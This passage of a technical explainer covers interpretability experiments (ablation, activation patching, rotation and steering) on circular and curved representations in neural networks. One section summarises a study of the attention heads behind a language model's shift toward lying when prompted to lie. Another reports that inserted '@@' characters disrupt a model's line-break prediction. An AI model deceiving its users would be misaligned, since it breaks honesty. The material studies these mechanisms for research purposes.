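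Disconnecting the opposite set of units reverses the direction of the errors, which general damage can't easily explain. The experiment succeeds because it tested a prediction about the direction of the error as well as a loss of accuracy. The case is also unusually favourable because the network is small, has a single task and outputs the heading directly.

### Patching that changes two things at once

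In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (October 2026) used patching to investigate a rotation inside language models. They averaged a model's activations over true statements and over false ones, and took the difference between the averages as a "factuality direction". They calculated one such direction for prompts that asked the model to be honest and another for prompts that asked it to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, diverged in the middle layers, and were almost opposite by the later ones. The angle between them is a geometric relation between activation vectors, and the model need not encode it as a quantity.

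To look for the cause, Yang and colleagues ran the model on honest prompts but replaced (patched) the output of attention heads with their average output on lying prompts. Most heads had little effect on the answer when patched alone. They then patched the most influential heads together, up to 30 at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards the lie and how much of the rotation appeared. The two effects grew together, and a handful of heads produced most of the change in the answer. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either.

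Yang and colleagues infer that the answer and the rotation have a common cause, since the heads could change each of them separately. They don't conclude that the rotation makes the model lie. To test that, researchers would have to rotate the direction without patching the heads, or patch the heads while holding the direction fixed. The team also found the rotation when a model had to give an object's location from another person's viewpoint, but the patching experiment covered only lying.

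The same problem arises with tuned units. Patching an early head can change both a later unit's tuning curve and the network's answer even if the answer doesn't depend on that unit.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) used patching to choose heads and ablation to test them. The prompts described everyday situations, such as a painting to the north of someone who then turns around. The researchers looked for heads that affected the answer when a relation changed, such as "north of" to "south of", and heads that affected it when an object changed, such as a painting to a mountain. They then zeroed these heads and measured how well the model's pattern of right and wrong answers still matched people's. Removing object-sensitive heads reduced the match sharply, but removing relation-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random heads did.

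The model may still use direction, since the patching had already shown that the relation heads influence its answers. People were right only 71% of the time, so agreement with them doesn't measure correct reasoning. The object heads also tended to lie in earlier layers, where damage is often greater, while the random heads came from the whole model. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would show how much of the difference was due to layer.

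### Why removing an important unit may do nothing

Ablating a single unit often has no effect because other units carry the same information. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), one unit in a language model separated function words, such as "the" and "of", from words with more content. Ablating this unit changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001. But removing the whole direction that held the distinction, which removed it from every unit at once, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because activations usually vary very little along a random direction in a large space. A control direction with as much variation as the removed one would be a stricter test.

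To remove a heading in this way, we have to remove a plane rather than a single direction. If u and v are perpendicular vectors of length one that hold the cosine and sine, the new activation vector is

x′ = x − (x · u) u − (x · v) v

Removing only the cosine direction u would leave the sine, so the network could still tell 90° from 270°. If the network also stores the heading at higher frequencies, the planes for those frequencies must be removed too.

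The rest of the network may also compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair. One cause is normalization, because transformers usually rescale the residual stream to a standard size before a layer uses it. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the stream along the direction that represents east, and everything else adds a total of 1 at right angles to it. After rescaling to a length of one, the east signal is 4/√17, or 0.97. Removing one head halves the signal before rescaling, but after rescaling it only falls to 2/√5, or 0.89.

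A later head can also change its output in response to the ablation. For instance, it might add a signal for east only when the earlier head hasn't, so it would contribute nothing in the intact network and take over after the ablation. To check for this, researchers can record how later heads change after an ablation, then repeat the ablation while holding those heads at their values from the intact network. If the damage is much greater the second time, the later heads were compensating.

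### Why removing an irrelevant unit may cause failure

Ablation can also make a unit look more relevant to an angle than it is. A unit may supply a constant that later layers depend on, like the constant 10 from unit A, and zeroing it could disrupt every task. Mean ablation preserves the constant, but even an average can be unnatural alongside the other activations. A useful check is to resample the unit's activation from inputs with the same heading, which changes the activation but keeps the heading correct. If this does as much damage as resampling from other headings, the loss of the heading can't be the cause.

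A more basic difficulty remains even when the damage is limited to one task. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so the right answer was known in advance. The simulation ran the start of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

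Jonas and Kording removed each of a chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Some of these 385 were necessary for only one game, but none is specialized for that game, so it would be a mistake to report finding a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, which the game happens to use at a point where the others don't.

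Jonas and Kording also plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, including some with a single peak, but the five shown as examples are not directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. They suggest that the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

A "Donkey Kong transistor" would pass the unrelated-task control, since the other games still run without it. Passing that control shows that a task depends on a unit but not what the unit contributes. In the compass network, removing a neuron that only detects red pixels at the right-hand edge could damage answers about east but not about colour. Jonas and Kording argue that removing parts would reveal more if researchers could isolate a single function. For a heading, this means using several tasks that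 share the heading but little else, such as naming it, naming the opposite heading and judging whether it lies within 90° of north. The dials would also vary in colour and position. Removing a unit that carries the heading for all these tasks should affect them all, whereas removing the red-pixel detector should not.

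## Experiments that change the encoded angle

Researchers can change the encoded angle by a chosen amount and check whether the network's answer changes to match. This is a stronger test than removing a unit because a damaged network may give any wrong answer, but it is unlikely to keep giving the one the researcher predicted.

### Rotating an activation

Suppose a language model's activation x at the word "Monday" holds the day of the week as a point on a circle. Let m be the centre of the circle, and let u and v be perpendicular directions of length one that hold the cosine and sine. The point's coordinates are

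c = (x − m) · u and s = (x − m) · v

Rotating the point by an angle δ gives

c′ = c cos δ − s sin δ and s′ = c sin δ + s cos δ

and the new activation is

x′ = x + (c′ − c) u + (s′ − s) v

Everything outside the plane of u and v stays the same.

If Monday lies at (1, 0), rotating it by three sevenths of a turn moves it to (−0.90, 0.43), where Thursday normally lies. A model asked for "two days after Monday" should then answer Saturday instead of Wednesday. The same rotation should change the answer to "five days after Monday" from Saturday to Tuesday. Rotating by half a day, about 26°, should split the model's probability between two neighbouring days.

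Changing a single tuned unit isn't enough for this test, because a rotation usually changes both the cosine and the sine.

Researchers often take u and v from a linear probe, but the directions that best read an angle may differ from those along which the activation moves when the angle changes. In the earlier example of a heading decoder, unit A held h + 3p and unit B held p, so the decoder computed h as A − 3B. When h rises by 1, A rises by 1 and B doesn't change. If an experiment instead moves the activation along the decoder's weights until the decoded h rises by 1, A rises by 0.1 and B falls by 0.3. If the next layer reads only A, it receives a tenth of the change it would receive if h itself rose by 1.

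### Addition on a circle

An early and unusually complete account of a network that calculates with angles comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. The network learned to place each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves it by k/113 of a turn. Writing w for that angle, the network adds two numbers with the identities

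cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1, because eight steps make nearly one full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and this wrong answer scores only 1.4.

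Individual heads and neurons followed the same pattern. One head's attention to the first number rose and fell at frequency 35. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation. An ordinary selectivity score would not detect this tuning. A neuron with frequency 42 peaks 42 times as the input runs from 0 to 112, so its vector length is about zero when the 113 inputs are spaced once around a circle.

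Nanda and colleagues tested their proposed formula by removing frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any one of the formula's five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. They also removed from the MLP activations the ten directions that represent the five cosines and sines, and the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. These experiments show that the network depends on the formula's frequencies and on little else, but they don't test the effect of rotating an encoded angle.

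To find such circles, we have to put the inputs in the right order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines transformers trained on modular multiplication, whose internal activity had looked unstructured in earlier analyses. Structure appears when the numbers are ordered by powers of a suitable base. For multiplication modulo 7 with base 3, the order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and each step multiplies by 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their positions. They are two and three steps from 1, so the product is five steps from 1, at the number 5, which is the remainder of 12 divided by 7. A neuron with a smooth tuning curve in this order would look erratic if we plotted its responses from 1 to 6.

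### One circle, two algorithms

Two networks can place numbers on the same kind of circle and use it differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer added the angles by multiplication, as in the formulas above, which they call the Clock algorithm. A version whose attention weights were constant also learned circles, but it averaged the two input points and worked out the answer from their midpoint. They call this the Pizza algorithm. The scores it produces are

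|cos w(a − b)/2| cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 3 and 4, which are neighbours on a clock face, it is 0.97. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall at the centre. The network therefore can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 on that circle, although the Clock algorithm can.

When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, this formula explained about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Their other measurements were consistent with this. For example, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in the second network but only weakly in the first.

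A rotation experiment could also distinguish the Clock and Pizza algorithms if it recorded the strength of the answer. For example, in 3 + 4 on a clock face, rotating the 3 by seven hours moves it to 10, opposite the 4. A single Clock circle would then support the new answer, 2, as strongly as it had supported 7, while a single Pizza circle would support no answer.

The second network also contained circles that it hardly used. Three of its circles were enough for 99.7% accuracy. Three others gave only 16.7%, although they were just as visible in the embeddings and a search for circular structure alone would have counted them too. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these three helped early in training and later became unnecessary.

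### Weekdays and months in language models

These small networks were trained only on arithmetic. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues looked for circles in language models trained on ordinary text. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the combined output of some groups placed the days of the week, or the months of the year, in order around a circle.

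They then asked the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 did about as well as guessing on these questions, even though it has clear circles for both. The circles may help it with other text.

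For the other two models, Engels and colleagues changed the day or month on the circle. They reduced the activation at that word to its top five principal components and trained a probe to find the circle within them. They then moved the point to the position of another day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. This removes information about the original value from the rest of the activation, but it changes more than a pure rotation does.

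In early layers, changing the encoded angle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the target day. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the target answer's logit was on average 2.58 higher than the original answer's. A difference of that size makes the target answer about 13 times as likely as the original.

Repeating the experiment with the plane from the sparse autoencoder, which had learned it from general text rather than from these questions, gave a slightly smaller average lead of 2.01. But when the layer 8 directions were used in layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the ordinary probe's plane had no effect. The autoencoder seems to have found directions closer to the ones the model uses across layers.

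Engels and colleagues also placed the point at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle. This is good evidence that Mistral 7B reads the day from this plane, but weaker evidence that it adds days by rotating around the circle, because a later layer could read "Thursday" from the point's position and then calculate the answer another way.

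### Adding months as ordinary numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B, does calculate in another way. When asked a question such as "What is six months after August?", it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

The model's mistakes suggested that it computes an ordinary sum and then converts it to a month, rather than rotating around a circle of months. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of those that went past December. With rotation, crossing December should not make a question harder. Patching gave more direct evidence. Inserting part of the activation from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem usually made the model answer 14 or, oddly, 114, and never a month. Patching in the other direction, from 6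 + 8 into a month question, tended to produce February.

Feucht and colleagues trained probes on addition problems and found that the sum lies on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), had used ablation to show that language models depend on periods of 2, 5 and 10 for ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues added the finding that Llama uses the same circles for months, weekdays and hours.

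To change the answer to "four months after March" from July to June, an experimenter has to change the sum from 7 to 6, which requires rotating each circle by a different angle.

| Period of the circle | Angle for 7 | Angle for 6 | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | −180° |
| 5 | 144° | 72° | −72° |
| 10 | 252° | 216° | −36° |
| 20 | 126° | 108° | −18° |
| 50 | 50.4° | 43.2° | −7.2° |

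Feucht and colleagues steered the model in this way at layer 18, using the probes they had trained on addition. Averaged over prompts, the most likely answer usually moved to the target. Steering also worked for weekdays and hours, which were not in the probes' training data.

The calculation depends largely on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Each neuron responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the same period, so the neurons can be grouped by period. Zeroing all 28 lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. Two of the 28 distinguish odd sums from even ones. Without them, the model gave more probability to numbers just above and below the answer.

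These neurons show that a selectivity score can be low because it was computed on the wrong variable. One neuron with a period of 10 responds to both 06:00 and 16:00. A unit that responded equally at those two times and at no others would have a vector length of only 0.26 on a 24-hour circle, but 1 on a circle with a period of 10, where the two times fall at the same point.

### Gaps in the evidence from steering

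The steering experiment has an important weakness. The experimenters enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size, according to the paper. The research company Goodfire admits the weakness in a footnote to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, its May 2026 summary of the work, and calls the resulting story "compelling, but incomplete". Changing 7 to 6 on the circle with period 10 would normally move the point by 0.62 of the radius. With the enlargement, the point moves by 9.2 times the original radius, about 15 times as far.

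Feucht and colleagues suggest that the circles alone may not fully override later processing. Their choice of directions could also contribute, because they changed the activation along the probes' weights. Such a change can have a much smaller effect than a natural one, as in the example with units A and B.

The averages also obscure differences between prompts. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". The paper covers only one model and questions about counting forwards, and it does not establish how the model turns 14 into February.

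When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday sums into addition problems, the results fitted a numbering in which Monday is 5. Steering, however, worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2, and they say they have no good explanation. The two numberings may be the same. If Monday is 5, the next Saturday is 10 and the next Monday is 12. Steering for weekdays used only circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, on which 10 is at the same point as 0, and 12 at the same point as 2.

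In a follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether blurred circles explain the model's mistakes. They fine-tuned the same model to place the month and the number of months to add more precisely on their circles, without training it on the answers. Accuracy on a harder set of month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

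They then copied only the sharpened circle positions into the original model. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and patching a random subspace of the same size had just as little effect. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, so fine-tuning the circles had evidently changed something else that mattered more. This fits an earlier result from Feucht and colleagues, who found by patching that Llama had often computed the right sum even when it answered a month question incorrectly. Many of its errors therefore probably arise when it converts the sum to a month, and sharper circles for the inputs would not correct those errors.

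### Character counts on a curve

Similar experiments work for quantities that are continuous but not circular. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, but its input tokens don't come with character counts.

Ten sparse features respond to different ranges of this count, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to different locations. The ranges widen as the count increases. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. In three dimensions, the curve resembles a helix.

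Vector length is the wrong score for features that encode a character count, because the count doesn't wrap around. Spreading the counts from 1 to 150 around a circle would put 1 next to 150, though 1 marks the start of a line and 150 the end of a very long one. Researchers can still plot a tuning curve and measure its peak and width. They can also move an activation along the curve that the counts trace in activation space and predict the result.

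Some attention heads detect the end of a line by comparing the current character count with the width of earlier lines. Their query and key matrices rotate the curves that encode count and width relative to each other, so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. Each head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One head can't distinguish five remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

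Gurnee and colleagues tested the count by changing it. In their main example, the lines were 50 characters wide, the current line contained 42, and the next word was "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters, so it doesn't fit, and the model predicted a line break. They replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count c:

x′ = x − μ(42) + μ(c)

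If the model uses this count, a value of 40 or less should leave room for the word on the line. Changing only the curve's six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions greatly increased its errors in predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens.

This account also predicted that certain input text could mislead the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in code diffs. Inserting these characters into ordinary text drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

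Todd and colleagues found a similar helix in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing its three dimensions made the model much worse at placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. But replacing the helix with a sharper one from a fine-tuned model only reduced the average error from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. As with months, the model depends on the representation, but sharpening it is not enough to correct the model's mistakes.

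### Can a patch create the effect it measures?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) objected in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing part of an activation can produce the predicted answer even when the model doesn't normally use that part. The changed part may combine two directions, one that varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output, and one that affects the output but doesn't normally vary.

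Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and later layers read only the second. The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The prompts differ only in the first coordinate, which has no effect on the answer. The second coordinate is dormant: it could affect the answer but is 0 on both prompts. Patching from A into B along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 changes the activation on B from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This makes the second coordinate active, and the answer may change to A's. Replacing the whole activation on B with (1, 0) would not change the answer.

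A dormant pathway can imitate a whole circle. Suppose a heading θ travels through the residual stream and bypasses an MLP layer. That layer also holds a copy of the heading, but in directions that its output matrix discards. A plane that mixes this copy with dormant directions could make a patch from θ to θ′ add

(cos θ′ − cos θ, sin θ′ − sin θ)

to the stream. The stream already holds (cos θ, sin θ), so the total is exactly (cos θ′, sin θ′). Every rotation would give the predicted answer, although the layer normally contributes nothing to it.

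Makelov and colleagues found illusions of this kind in language models and argue that they are common in MLP layers. These layers usually have many more neurons than the residual stream has coordinates. In the modular addition network, for example, 512 neurons write to a stream of 128 coordinates, so the output matrix discards at least 384 directions. A plane trained to produce the largest effect can easily include some of these discarded directions. Patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem, because later layers have no other source of information about that token at that point.

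In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also rejects explanations that both sides would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. The first point has some merit. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) on A and (−1, −1) on B, and later layers still use only the second coordinate. The diagonal direction again includes a coordinate with no effect, but patching along it reproduces the natural change exactly. The problem arises only when the part that affects the output doesn't normally vary with the angle.

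Researchers can test whether a patch to the plane activates a dormant pathway by also replacing the whole activation. If only the patch to the plane changes the answer, it has probably activated such a pathway. In the weekday experiments, replacing the whole activation had at least as large an effect as changing the circle, which is evidence against a dormant pathway there.

### Checking a rotation

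A rotation experiment should test every possible rotation around the circle. For weekdays, applying each of the six possible rotations to 49 questions gives 294 predictions. A model that always answers "Saturday" after the intervention would match only one in seven predictions. Plotting the observed shift against the predicted shift would also show whether the model's answers move in the right direction but not far enough.

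The plane should also work on prompts that were not used to find it. A researcher could find it without any prompts about Thursday, then rotate Monday by three sevenths of a turn. If the model uses the angle, it should answer as if the day were Thursday. Other tests could reword the question or ask for "two days before Monday", where the same rotation should change the answer from Saturday to Tuesday. The addition probes also worked on months and hours, which is valuable evidence of this kind because a plane that worked only through a quirk of the addition prompts would be unlikely to steer other tasks.

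The remaining alternative is that any sufficiently large change would alter the answer. Rotating a point on a circle of radius r by an angle δ moves it a distance of

2r sin(δ/2)

which is 1.95r for three sevenths of a turn. Moving the point outwards by the same distance leaves its angle unchanged, so "two days after Monday" should still give Wednesday. Moves of this length in directions outside the plane should not produce Saturday either. As in ablation experiments, the activation should normally vary about as much along these control directions as it does in the plane.

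A control for the steering of sums in Llama would enlarge each circle tenfold without rotating it. If the model still gave its original answer, the enlargement alone could not explain why steering changes the answer. Even then, a rotation that worked at the circles' normal size would be much better evidence of how the model ordinarily uses the angle.
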